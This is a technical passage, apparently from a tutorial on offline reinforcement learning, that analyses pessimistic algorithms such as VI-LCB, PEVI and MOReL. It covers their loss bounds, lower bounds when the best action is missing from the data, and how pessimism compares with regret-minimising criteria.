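Rashidinejad and colleagues carry out this analysis for discounted processes, which have no last step to start from. Their algorithm, VI-LCB, starts with all values at 0 and repeats the penalized update for T = log N/(1 − γ) rounds, using a fresh part of the data each time. It changes a state's value and chosen action only when the new value is higher. Stopping after T rounds adds an error of at most 1/((1 − γ)N), which is negligible.

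VI-LCB's loss is of order √(S C*/((1 − γ)^5 N)), ignoring logarithms. The loss grows with the 5/2 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), for three reasons. Each penalty is proportional to the largest possible value, which is 1/(1 − γ). The penalties add up over the effective horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Splitting the data into about log N/(1 − γ) parts leaves less for each round, which contributes a factor of 1/√(1 − γ).

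The table compares the rates with lower bounds, which no method can beat in the worst case. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic method | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit with at least two states | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Markov decision process, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)^4 N) | S/((1 − γ)^2 N) + √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)^3 N)) |
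| Markov decision process, any C* | √(S C*/((1 − γ)^5 N)) | the same as in the row above |

For a contextual bandit with 10 states and 10,000 entries, the formula gives a loss of 0.001 for expert data (C* = 1), 0.011 for a C* of 1.1 and 0.033 for a C* of 2. When the data is close to expert data, the loss falls as 1/N, so doubling the dataset halves it. Once C* exceeds 1 + S/N, the square-root term dominates, and halving the loss takes four times as much data.

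The term S/N comes from states where the log contains no example of the optimal action. If a state occurs with probability ρ, each logged sample has at least a ρ/C* chance of showing the optimal action in that state, so the chance that none of the N samples shows it is at most exp(−Nρ/C*). The expected loss from one state is then at most ρ × exp(−Nρ/C*). This is small for common states because the log almost certainly contains an example, and small for rare states because they seldom occur. It never exceeds about 0.37 × C*/N, and S states together can lose up to S times that.

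The factor C* − 1 comes from dividing the other states into two groups. In the first group, the optimal action has over ten times as many entries as all other actions combined, which makes its penalty so much smaller that LCB almost always chooses it, however small its advantage in reward. Only the second group contributes to the square-root term, and the total probability of its states is at most a constant multiple of C* − 1.

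Imitation by choosing the most frequent action works very well in a bandit with a C* below 2, but it fails here. With a C* of 1.2, the optimal actions may account for only 83% of the entries. The other 17% can be concentrated in a few states that make up about a fifth of all cases, and there suboptimal actions can be as frequent as optimal ones. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this rule's loss can stay at C* − 1 or more no matter how large the dataset becomes.

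For Markov decision processes, their upper and lower bounds differ in two ways. First, VI-LCB may need more data than the lower bound requires by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Second, for C* between about 1 + 1/N and a constant such as 1.1, the upper bound contains C* where the lower bound contains C* − 1.

Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal in this middle range and that their proof is too loose. In a contextual bandit, a much smaller penalty is enough to give the optimal action the highest score. In a process with more steps, the scores also include estimated future values, and a difference between those could outweigh the difference in penalties. Rashidinejad and colleagues obtained the C* − 1 rate for one three-step example by treating large and small differences in value separately.

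These rates describe how the loss scales, and they can be far from the algorithm's actual guarantee on a real dataset. VI-LCB's penalty is (1/(1 − γ)) × √(L/m), where m is the number of entries for the state-action pair in the current part of the data and L is 2,000 times a logarithm. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 entries, L is about 35,000, and the algorithm splits the data into 93 parts of roughly 107 entries each. Every penalty then exceeds the largest possible value. A single pair would need more than three million entries for its penalty to fall below that value in every part. A practical version has to use a much smaller penalty, which the proof doesn't cover.

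### Penalties based on variance

The gap in horizon dependence comes partly from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}). If an action nearly always leads to the same next state, this quantity hardly varies, and a few entries are enough to estimate its mean quite precisely. Bernstein's inequality accounts for this with a penalty of order √(Var/N_h) + H/N_h, where Var is the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value.

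Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use such a penalty in an algorithm that otherwise resembles PEVI. For n recorded runs, the main part of their bound is

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d*_h(s, a) × √(Var_h(s, a)/(n μ_h(s, a))),

where d*_h and μ_h are the frequencies of the pair at step h under the optimal policy and in the data, and Var_h is the true variance of the reward plus the next state's optimal value. It holds if the behavior policy sometimes visits every pair that one optimal policy uses.

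With this bound, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as H³ in the worst case, compared with H⁴ for the simpler penalty. Over a whole run, the variances at each step add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The simpler penalty uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in effect allows for a variance of up to H² at each of the H steps, or H³ in total.

The bound is also more informative than one based on C*, which depends only on the worst ratio of occupancy to data. Yin and Wang weight each state-action pair by its own ratio and variance, so a poorly covered pair adds little to the bound if its outcome is almost certain or the optimal policy rarely visits it. With deterministic transitions and rewards, the main term of the bound is zero and the loss falls as 1/n.

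In the two-step example, Left and Right each lead to a certain next state, so the first-step penalty shrinks to H/N, or 0.005 for Left and 0.02 for Right. With the second-step penalties unchanged, Left scores 0.445 and Right 0.38. The smaller first-step penalties narrow the difference slightly, but PEVI would still choose Left, because Right's score is reduced mainly by the second-step penalty, which is based on only four noisy rewards.

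Some earlier methods also reached the best dependence on the horizon, but only for very large datasets. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that one of these methods needed on the order of H⁹SC* entries before its rate became optimal, which is a billion times SC* when the horizon H is 10. They call this data requirement a burn-in cost and prove that a simpler algorithm can avoid it.

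Their algorithm is a version of VI-LCB with a variance-based penalty. For discounted processes, it uses the whole dataset in every round instead of splitting the data across rounds. Splitting was meant to avoid dependence between the data and the estimated values, and the proof handles that dependence with a leave-one-out argument. To come within ε of the optimal value, the algorithm needs on the order of S C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) entries, ignoring logarithms. For an effective horizon of 10, the factor that depends on the horizon falls from 100,000 to 1,000.

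Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the upper and lower bounds no longer differ in their dependence on the horizon. Their result holds for every ε up to the largest possible value. They state both bounds in terms of a modified coefficient that is never larger than C*. Because this coefficient doesn't have the form C* − 1, their result doesn't establish the rate that Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured for nearly expert data.

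### The worst value function consistent with the data

PEVI and VI-LCB lower the score of each state-action pair separately. This can be too cautious, because the lowest plausible values of different pairs may not be possible at the same time.

Suppose a policy leads to one of two states with equal probability. One state is known to give a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the data doesn't show which is which. Since either state could be the one that gives 0, a method that lowers each state's value separately assigns 0 to both, and therefore 0 to the policy. But the policy's average reward is 0.5 whichever state gives the 1.

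Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this kind of excess. Their learner starts with a set F of candidate Q-functions and a set Π of policies. For each policy π, it keeps only the functions that approximately satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. These functions form the version space of π. The score of π is the lowest value that any function in its version space assigns to π in the initial state s_0, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest score:

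π̂ = argmax over π in Π of [min over f in F_π of f(s_0, π)],

where F_π is the version space and f(s_0, π) is the average of f(s_0, a) over the actions that π may take. In the example, F_π contains two functions, and both give 0.5 in the initial state. The score is therefore 0.5.

To decide whether f belongs to the version space, the learner computes the average of (f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))² over the data. Even the true Q-function has a large squared error when the next states are random, so the learner subtracts the smallest error that any function f′ in F achieves when it predicts the same targets, r + γ f(s′, π). The difference measures how far f is from satisfying the Bellman equation, and f stays in the version space if this difference is below a threshold that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of entries in the data.

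The basic guarantee follows from the same argument as in a bandit. If every version space contains the true Q-function of its policy, the loss relative to any comparator π is at most the width of π's version space, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values that functions in F_π assign to π in the initial state. This width shrinks as 1/√n if the data covers π. Xie and colleagues measure coverage by how much larger a function's Bellman error can be on the states and actions the policy visits than on the data. Their coefficient is never larger than C^π, and it can be much smaller if the functions in F can differ only slightly where data is missing.

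The method requires F to contain a good approximation of each policy's Q-function, a condition known as realizability. If F leaves out the true Q-function, the lowest value in the version space may not be a lower bound. F must also satisfy completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in F gives something close to a function in F. Completeness is a less natural condition, since adding functions to F can break it. Jiang and Xie point out that realizability alone is often not enough in reinforcement learning, unlike in most other areas of machine learning.

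The other difficulty is computation, because the learner has to search over all policies and, for each one, over all functions in its version space. Xie and colleagues therefore offer a practical variant that replaces the strict threshold with a penalty on the Bellman error and improves the policy gradually, though its guarantee is somewhat weaker. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for offline learning from preferences, uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as the base algorithm in its analysis. In that analysis, the runs contain only states and actions, and the reward function is a separate input.

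### What "minimax optimal" and "best effort" mean

Jin and colleagues describe PEVI as minimax optimal and its policy as the "best effort" that the dataset allows. Readers can easily take both terms to mean more than they do.

Their lower bound is a worst-case result. For any algorithm, there is some process and some compliant dataset on which the algorithm's expected loss is at least a constant times the optimal policy's uncertainty, which in a small problem is roughly Σ_h E_π*[1/√N_h(s_h, a_h)]. As in the bandit proof, the argument uses two problems that an algorithm cannot reliably distinguish using the data. In both processes, only the first action matters, because it leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to a state that gives 0.

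PEVI's upper bound contains the same sum, multiplied by a logarithm and a factor of order dH, where d is the number of features. In a problem without shared features, d is the number of state-action pairs. With 10 states, 5 actions and H = 10 steps, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of 500 or more. Later results for small problems are much tighter.

Even an exact match would not make PEVI the best algorithm for a particular problem. If Right really gives a reward of 0.9 in the two-step example, a greedy learner chooses it and gets 0.4 more than PEVI. Minimax optimality means only that no algorithm has a substantially better guarantee over the whole class of problems. Yin and Wang's lower bound is stronger because it applies to each problem separately. For each problem, there is a similar one that the data can hardly distinguish from it, and every algorithm must lose about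 as much reward as their upper bound allows on one of the two.

Minimax optimality also depends on the class of problems considered. If the class places no bound on C*, even a policy chosen without looking at the data is minimax optimal up to a constant.

Xie and colleagues call a guarantee "best effort" if it ensures a nearly optimal policy when coverage is good and weakens gradually as coverage gets worse, until it no longer ensures any improvement over the policy that collected the data. The learner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all scenarios consistent with the dataset. Because the dataset has only four entries for Right's better action, that policy is Left.

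## What happens when the best action is missing from the data?

The guarantees for pessimistic methods weaken gradually as the best action becomes rarer in the data. If the behavior policy never takes that action, more data from the same source does not help, and no offline method can rule out a loss. A two-action bandit is enough to prove this.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose actions A and B are available, and the behavior policy always chooses A, which gives an average reward of 0.5. In one world B gives a reward of 1, and in another it gives 0. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so any given dataset of N entries is equally likely in both.

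A learner turns the dataset into a choice, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Let p be the overall probability that it chooses B. Because the datasets have the same distribution in both worlds, p is also the same in both. The learner's regret is its average shortfall from the best action:

- If B gives 1, the best reward is 1 and the learner gets p + (1 − p)/2 on average. Its regret is (1 − p)/2.
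- If B gives 0, the best reward is 0.5 and the learner gets (1 − p)/2 on average. Its regret is p/2.

The two regrets always add up to 1/2, so the larger one is at least 1/4. This bound does not depend on the dataset size N. The earlier lower bound for bandits with a finite C* also used two similar worlds, but those produced slightly different data, so a learner with enough entries could tell them apart.

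This limit applies to every offline method that assumes no link between A and B. The greedy rule, LCB, imitation and a neural network trained on the log all choose B with some probability p, and no value of p avoids the bound. A learner can do better only if it has reason to rule out one of the worlds, for example because B is known to resemble A. LCB always chooses A, so its regret is 0.5 in one world and 0 in the other. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the learner should guard against low reward or high regret.

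The unavoidable regret depends on how good the recorded action is. If A gives m instead of 0.5, the two regrets are (1 − p)(1 − m) and pm, and the larger is at least m(1 − m). This bound is only 0.09 for m = 0.9, because A already earns most of what is possible. It is zero for m = 0, because B never earns less than A.

More untried actions can increase the worst-case regret. Suppose there are two, one giving 1 and the other 0, and the data doesn't show which is which. Averaged over the two possible worlds, A and both untried actions each give 0.5, so every learner also averages 0.5. The best reward is 1 in both worlds, so the regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. If one of 100 untried actions gives 1 and the rest give 0, a random guess among them earns only 0.01 on average, so the learner does better to stay with A.

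### Which guarantees survive

In the world where B gives 1, C* is 1/0, which is infinite, so a loss bound proportional to √(C*/N) is infinite for every N. LCB's direct bound is twice the comparator's penalty. An untried action has a penalty of 1, so this bound is 2. Both bounds are true but vacuous, since no loss can exceed 1.

PEVI's bound adds up the penalties for the state-action pairs the optimal policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. This makes the bound less sensitive to rare gaps in the data than one based on C*. If the optimal policy visits one unrecorded pair in 1% of runs, C* is infinite, but that pair adds no more than about 0.02 × H to PEVI's bound. The bound becomes vacuous when the optimal policy often visits unrecorded pairs. If it does so at every step, each penalty can be of order H and their sum of order H², as Yin and Wang point out, although no policy can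 lose more than H.

Jiang and Xie note that a pessimistic guarantee can be informative even if the data does not cover the optimal policy, because the guarantee remains valid for other comparator policies and the analyst can choose any that the data does cover. The total loss is at most the chosen comparator's shortfall from the optimal policy plus the error bound for that comparator. Only the error bound shrinks as the data grows.

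With 10,000 entries for A, two actions and δ = 0.05, LCB's error bound against A is about 0.03. If B gives 1, the bound on the total loss is about 0.53, of which 0.5 is permanent. Nobody can calculate the permanent part from the log, because it depends on the value of B. For problems with many steps, theorists have bounded it in terms of how often, or how soon, the optimal policy leaves the covered pairs.

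### How often the optimal policy leaves the data

Yin and Wang prove a bound that assumes nothing about the behavior policy, so it applies even to data from a doctor who gives every patient the same treatment. Their analysis modifies the decision process so that any state-action pair the behavior policy never visits at a given step gives zero reward and leads to an extra state, where the run stays with zero reward until the end. All other pairs work as before.

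Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for the learned policy π̂ and n recorded runs is

V* − V^π̂ ≤ Σ_{h=2}^{H+1} P(π* has left before step h) + Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d†_h(s, a) × √(Var†_h(s, a)/(n μ_h(s, a))) + H³/(n μ_min).

A policy "has left" once it takes an uncovered pair. The double sum runs over covered pairs only. Here d†_h and Var†_h are the optimal policy's visit frequencies and variances in the modified process, and μ_min is the smallest positive visit frequency in the data. The last two terms shrink as n grows, leaving the first sum as a permanent gap.

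If a run first leaves at step t, it adds 1 to the gap for each step from t + 1 to H + 1, or H − t + 1 in total. This is the most reward a run can collect from step t onwards. With H = 20 and an optimal policy that leaves at step 16 in 10% of runs, the gap is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The gap lies between 0 and H, and it is 0 if the data covers the optimal policy.

The proof combines three comparisons:

1. The optimal policy earns less in the modified process than in the real one, but the difference is at most the gap. The two processes are identical until the policy leaves.
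2. In the modified process, no pair has an unknown outcome, because every missing pair leads to the extra state by construction. The usual pessimistic analysis therefore bounds the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal policy there.
3. The learned policy earns at least as much in the real process as in the modified one, because real rewards are never below 0.

The gap is an upper limit on the permanent loss, because it includes all the reward that the optimal policy might collect after leaving the data, with nothing subtracted for what the learned policy earns instead. In the two-action bandit, the gap is 1 when B gives 1, but LCB loses only 0.5. Yin and Wang therefore overstate the loss when they describe the gap as one that the learner must suffer.

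An analyst can use the data to estimate how often any policy they can write down would reach a state-action pair outside the data, because this depends only on what happens before the first such pair. This doesn't work for the optimal policy, because the data isn't enough to identify it.

### How soon the optimal policy leaves the data

A missing action late in a run matters less than one at the start. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, express this through a hitting time. Their method, also called MOReL, builds a pessimistic version of the process and looks for the best policy in it:

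1. Fit a model of the transition probabilities to the data.
2. Classify a state-action pair as known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within α of the truth. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Classify all other pairs as unknown.
3. Make every unknown pair lead to a state named HALT, which the run can never leave and which gives the lowest possible reward at every step.
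4. Find a nearly optimal policy for the resulting process.

Rewards in this analysis lie between −R_max and R_max, and γ is the discount factor. The hitting time T is the step, counted from 0, at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown pair, and it is infinite if that never happens. The learned policy's loss satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_π + (4R_max/(1 − γ)) × D_0 + (4γR_max/(1 − γ)²) × α + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) × E[γ^T],

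where J is a policy's expected discounted reward, ε_π is the error from imperfect planning and D_0 is the total variation distance between the true and estimated starting distributions. More computation reduces ε_π, and more data reduces D_0 and α. The term with the hitting time remains.

That term comes from the difference in return after step T. Until then, the real and pessimistic processes are the same apart from estimation errors. From then on, the real process can yield a return of at most R_max/(1 − γ), while HALT yields −R_max/(1 − γ). The difference is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γ^T because it arises only after T steps.

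The table compares the permanent gaps in the two bounds, each as a share of the largest possible loss. It uses H = 20 for Yin and Wang's bound and γ = 0.9 for Kidambi and colleagues' bound.

| When the optimal policy first leaves | Gap with a horizon of 20 | Gap with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step, in every run | 100% | 100% |
| At the 11th step, in every run | 50% | 35% |
| At the 20th step, in every run | 5% | 14% |
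| At the first step, in 5% of runs | 5% | 5% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

Both bounds leave out everything that happens after the policy first departs from the data, even if it would soon return to states the data covers. This is hard to avoid without further assumptions, because the data doesn't show where an unrecorded action leads.

With enough recorded runs, the only state-action pairs missing from the data are ones the behavior policy never takes, so its own hitting time is infinite. Kidambi and colleagues use this to prove that MOReL's policy is nearly as good as the behavior policy or better, whatever the optimal policy does. With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL's policy is at least as good as the behavior policy.

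They also give a looser bound, which replaces E[γ^T] with the optimal policy's total occupancy of unknown pairs divided by 1 − γ. It is looser because occupancy counts every visit to an unknown pair, while the hitting time T depends only on the first. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes one unknown action at the start and then returns to known pairs has an occupancy of 0.1, and the two bounds are equal. A policy that stays among unknown pairs from the start has an occupancy of 1, and the looser bound is ten times the largest possible loss. Yin and Wang criticize MOReL's guarantee for this kind of looseness, but their criticism applies only to the occupancy version.

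### A lower bound for long tasks

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every offline method. They state it in terms of the optimal policy's occupancy of unrecorded pairs, not its hitting time. For any γ from 0.95 up to 1, and any ε up to (1 − γ)/log(1/(1 − γ)), there is a process and a behavior policy for which this occupancy is at most ε, yet any policy learned only from the data loses at least

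(R_max/(4(1 − γ)²)) × ε/log(1/(1 − γ)).

The occupancy version of the upper bound grows in the same way, apart from a constant and the logarithm, which is 4.6 for γ = 0.99. The constant in the lower bound is unreliable because the occupancy in the proof's example can be nearly 10ε instead of ε. The result is better read as a statement about how the loss scales.

The example is a chain of states with three actions in each, and it has about 47 states when γ = 0.99. The learner is rewarded only for one action in the last state, which it can repeat forever. Some runs start in the first state and the rest start in the last. In the recorded runs, the behavior policy either moves back and forth between the first two states or stays in the last one and collects the reward. The data therefore shows that the last state is valuable, but not how to reach it from the second state.

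A learned policy has to guess which actions lead through the states in between. Whatever it guesses, the unrecorded actions could have effects that make those guesses bad without changing the data. This is the two-world argument again, with one world for each possible assignment of effects. The optimal policy reaches the last state in about 46 steps. Kidambi and colleagues calculate that a learned policy needs at least 1/(1 − γ)² steps on average, or 10,000 for γ = 0.99, and by then discounting leaves the reward with almost no value.

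In the two-action bandit, a learner could halve its worst-case regret by choosing at random. But guessing helps little in a long chain, where a policy has to choose correctly many times in a row.

### Better than every demonstrator

Even with these limits, a pessimistic learner can outperform all the people or programs that produced its data, because coverage depends on state-action pairs, not on complete runs.

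Suppose every run has two steps and passes through the same middle state. In half of the recorded runs, the agent takes a good first action, earning 1, and a poor second action, earning 0. In the other half, it takes a poor first action and a good second one. Each run earns 1 in total. A policy that takes both good actions earns 2, although no recorded run contains both.

At each step, the combined policy always takes an action that half of the runs took, so its coefficient is 1/0.5 = 2. The policies behind the recorded runs have the same coefficient, so the data covers the combined policy just as well.

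PEVI finds the combined policy. With 100 entries for each action and a penalty of 1/√N = 0.1, the good second action scores 0.9 and the poor one 0. The good first action then scores 1 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.8, and the poor one 0.8. PEVI can combine the two good actions because Jin and colleagues don't restrict how far the learned policy may depart from the behavior policy.

The advantage can be much larger in longer tasks. With ten steps and ten demonstrators, each good at a different step, every demonstrator earns 1 and the combined policy earns 10. But each good action appears in only a tenth of the runs, so the coefficient rises to 10 and the learner needs more data to identify the good actions reliably.

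The ceiling for a pessimistic learner is the best covered policy, meaning the best policy that uses only state-action pairs with positive probability in the data. Without further assumptions, no offline method can guarantee a higher return, because the data can't rule out that every uncovered pair earns nothing and leads to no useful state. A method may still exceed this ceiling by luck if it tries an action missing from the data.

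Che's tutorial sets a lower target. It describes the goal under single-policy coverage as learning a policy whose value is within a small ε of the behavior policy's, above or below. The combined policy fails this standard because it earns 2, while the recorded runs average 1. Che's later theorems, however, limit only how far the learned policy may fall short of a comparator, which can be any policy that the data covers.

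In one set of experiments on four simulated robots, MOReL also outperformed the policy that collected its data. Kidambi and colleagues collected all the data for each robot with a single, partly trained policy, which earned a total reward of around 1,000 on three of the robots and 4,000 on the fourth. MOReL's policies earned about 3,650 to 3,700 on the three and 6,000 on the fourth. When the data came from an untrained policy that acted at random, MOReL earned only about 1,000 to 2,700, even though the datasets were the same size.

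The neural networks in MOReL also generalize to states near the recorded ones, so recombination explains only part of these gains. Kidambi and colleagues chose some of the method's settings using trial runs in the real environment, which a strictly offline learner could not do.

Recombination is safe only if the recorded state is complete. Suppose one group of patients received drug X and then a placebo, while another received a placebo and then drug Y, and both groups did moderately well. If the record of the middle state omits the earlier treatment, a learner will combine X with Y, and the data can't show whether the two drugs interact badly because no patient took both. If the state includes the earlier treatment, the groups no longer share a middle state, so the data does not cover Y after X and a pessimistic learner avoids the combination.

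### Three ways for an action to be missing

An action may be missing because the behavior policy never takes it, in which case collecting more data with the same policy won't help. For example, if a hospital's rules forbid a treatment, more years of its records won't show what the treatment does.

If the behavior policy takes an action only rarely, that action's coefficient is large but finite, so more data helps and the loss is not permanent. Suppose there are two actions, one of which makes up 0.1% of the log's entries, so that its coefficient is 1,000. With δ = 0.05, LCB's penalty for that action falls to 0.1 after about 220 entries for it, which requires a log of about 220,000 entries. Collecting that much data may be impractical.

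It can be hard to tell from a log whether the behavior policy never takes an action or only takes it rarely. An action taken 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 entries. If an action doesn't appear in a log of that size, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is taken less than about 0.3% of the time. This is why the bound of Yin and Wang requires enough runs for every state-action pair with a positive probability to appear.

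An action may also be common in the log, but only in other states. For example, a hospital may have given a drug to thousands of adults but no children. The log then has no entries for the pair "child, drug", so a policy that gives the drug to children has an infinite coefficient. The two-world argument applies to this pair just as it does to an action nobody has tried, because results in children could be good or bad without changing the adult records. Doctors would still treat the adult results as some evidence, assuming that children and adults respond similarly. The basic theory doesn't make this assumption and treats every pair as separate.

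An action can also be missing from the data at only some steps. Yin and Wang allow rewards and transitions to change from one step to the next, so an action recorded in some state at step 3 but never at step 4 counts as missing at step 4. If rewards and transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool data across steps and use the step 3 record to fill the gap.

### When every recorded action scores zero

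A pessimistic method gives untried actions a low score but does not forbid them, so the learner avoids them only while some recorded action scores higher.

In PEVI, an unrecorded state-action pair scores 0, and a recorded pair scores higher only if its estimated value exceeds its penalty. If two recorded actions have average rewards of 0.03 and 0.05 and each has a penalty of 0.1, both score 0 and tie with every unrecorded action. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list may well choose an unrecorded one.

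This is consistent with PEVI's guarantee. If a recorded action scores 0, its true value is very probably at most twice its penalty, or 0.2 here. An untried action cannot earn less than 0, so the learner loses at most 0.2 relative to either recorded action by choosing one. If the recorded actions earn nothing, the learner loses nothing by choosing an untried one.

Yin and Wang overlook such ties in one step of a proof, where they assume that large penalties always keep the learned policy on recorded pairs. Their conclusion still holds because a score of 0 is never higher than an untried action's true value.

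LCB usually prevents such ties by giving untried actions a lower bound of −1. In MOReL's theory, HALT gives the lowest possible reward, so a tie can occur if every known option is just as bad. In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues set HALT's reward 30, 50, 100 or 200 below the lowest reward in the dataset, so an unknown pair ranks below even a very poor known option.

Ties are more dangerous if the bottom of the reward scale is not the worst possible outcome. Suppose a hospital scores treatments from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for full recovery. An untried drug might harm the patient, so its true value could be below 0. If every recorded treatment scores 0, PEVI may choose the untried drug, and its guarantee does not cover the harm. The hospital can prevent this by extending the scale to include harm, or by breaking ties in favor of recorded treatments.

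## Is the loss due to missing data or to pessimism?

When the best action is missing from the data, a pessimistic learner's loss has two sources. The first is the data, because no learner can tell from it how much the missing action returns. The second is the learner's goal, because a pessimist maximizes its worst-case return rather than trying to keep its regret small. Both parts can be measured in the simple two-action bandit, where A gives 0.5 and the untried action B gives either 1 or 0.

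### Three criteria for the same choice

How often the learner should choose B depends on the criterion:

- To maximize the worst-case return, the learner always chooses A. This secures 0.5 but risks a regret of 0.5.
- To minimize the worst-case regret, it flips a coin. Its regret is then 0.25 in both worlds, but it secures a return of only 0.25.
- A Bayesian learner gives each world a probability and maximizes the average return. If it thinks B is good with probability q, B's prior mean is q, and the learner takes B whenever q exceeds 0.5. It may then earn nothing.

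Jiang and Xie explain that maximizing return and minimizing regret are equivalent in most of reinforcement learning because the optimal return is a constant. But when a learner considers several possible worlds, the optimal return differs between them. Here it is 1 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so the two goals lead to different choices. Jiang and Xie treat the choice of criterion as a matter of preference and recommend analyzing an algorithm by the measure it uses. By that standard, LCB performs perfectly in this bandit. Someone who cares about missed opportunities will still want to know its regret.

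Suppose A gives m instead of 0.5. The pessimist's worst-case regret is then 1 − m. A learner that chooses B with probability 1 − m lowers the worst-case regret to m(1 − m), which is the unavoidable part. The difference, (1 − m)², is due to pessimism.

| Reward of A | Pessimist's secured return | Pessimist's worst regret | Unavoidable part | Part due to pessimism | Return secured by minimizing regret |
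|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Pessimism adds little regret when the recorded behavior is good, but when that behavior is bad, nearly all the worst-case regret comes from avoiding any other behavior.

When an untried action could be harmful, more of the loss is due to missing data. Suppose A gives 0.5 and the untried action B gives either 1 or −9. A learner that minimizes worst-case regret chooses B only 5% of the time, and its regret is still 0.475. A pessimist always chooses A and has a regret of 0.5 if B gives 1, so only 0.025 of its regret is due to pessimism. The effect can be similar when there are many untried actions and only one is good.

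The coin flip's regret of 0.25 is the average of its two possible outcomes, which have regrets of 0 and 0.5. A company with thousands of customers can get close to this average by flipping a separate coin for each customer, but a central bank that sets a single interest rate cannot.

### Worst-case regret does not favor pessimism

If every action has at least one entry, a learner has some evidence about all of them, and one might expect pessimism to come out ahead. As noted earlier, Xiao and colleagues prove that it doesn't when the number of entries per action is fixed and any action may be the best. Their result covers a whole family of rules, which choose the action with the highest index

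r̂(a) + α/√N(a).

A negative α gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives UCB. For every α between −β and β, where β is the usual width from Hoeffding's inequality, the worst-case regret is of order 1/√n_min, up to a logarithmic factor. Here n_min is the number of entries for the least-tried action. No rule can improve on this order. The result also holds for rules that are optimistic about some actions and pessimistic about others.

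A finer test compares a rule, on each bandit separately, with the best result that any minimax optimal rule achieves on that bandit. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule matches that result on every bandit, even approximately. Suppose two actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, and eight entries each in the data. A rule that compares their averages picks the worse action 2.3% of the time. If the first action is the better one, a rule that adds 1/√8, or about 0.35, to that action's average before comparing picks the worse one only 0.34% of the time, which is lower by a factor of about 7. With 32 entries each and an added 1/√32, the factor is about 25, and it keeps growing with more data. But if the second action is the better one, the same addition makes mistakes more likely, and we can't tell from the data in advance which rule to use.

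LCB is a rule of this kind. With two actions, it favors the one with more entries, while UCB favors the one with fewer. When Xiao and colleagues simulated such pairs and varied the difference in mean reward from −1 to 1, each rule was the best in half of the cases. LCB's share rose toward 100% as they added actions and gave a random subset of them plenty of data.

### Criteria that single out pessimism

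Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion by which LCB beats the greedy rule and UCB. They divide the regret on each bandit by the difficulty of predicting the best action's value, which they define as the average error of a good estimator when the best action is already known. This ratio is at most a constant times √(log N) for LCB, where N is the size of the dataset, but it can grow faster than that for the other two rules.

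In the earlier bandit, with mean rewards of 1 and 0, if the best action has 10,000 entries and the inferior action has one, the estimator's average error is about 0.008. The greedy rule's expected loss is about 0.16, which is 20 times as large. With a million entries for the best action, the ratio rises to 200. LCB's penalty prevents the loss from being so much larger than the error.

If the best action has the single entry and the inferior one has the 10,000, LCB nearly always chooses the inferior action and loses almost 1. But the best action's value is now hard to predict, with an average error of about 0.8, so the ratio is only slightly above 1 and LCB does well by this criterion. The criterion therefore allows large losses in just those cases where pessimism causes them.

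Xiao and colleagues call their result a characterization of pessimism and say that pessimism helps when the dataset is informative about the optimal value. Their result therefore can't show that pessimism is the right response when good behavior is missing from the data. A defender can reply that many real logs meet their condition, since doctors and drivers usually act competently and their good decisions appear often. The criterion is reasonable for such logs, but much less so for data from a policy that someone wants to replace because it is bad.

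Another argument for pessimism is that it counters overestimation. If a learner estimates the value of many policies and picks the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if each individual estimate is unbiased. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it disappointment when a policy earns less than its estimate. They require the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially, at a chosen rate, as the record gets longer. Among estimators that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the highest estimates.

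The worst-case estimate is the lowest average reward the policy could earn under any set of transition probabilities within a certain distance of the data. It can be used even when the data is a single long run from an unknown behavior policy, although computing it exactly is intractable in general. It justifies pessimism for a user who must not overpromise, but it doesn't bound how much better an untried action might have been.

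### Pessimism relative to a reference policy

Users often want to improve on a policy they already have. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply pessimism to the difference between a new policy's return and the behavior policy's. They call this relative pessimism, as opposed to the absolute pessimism of methods that bound the return itself. Their algorithm, ATAC, sets a policy π against a critic f, a candidate Q-function that makes π look as bad as possible compared with the behavior policy μ. The critic minimizes

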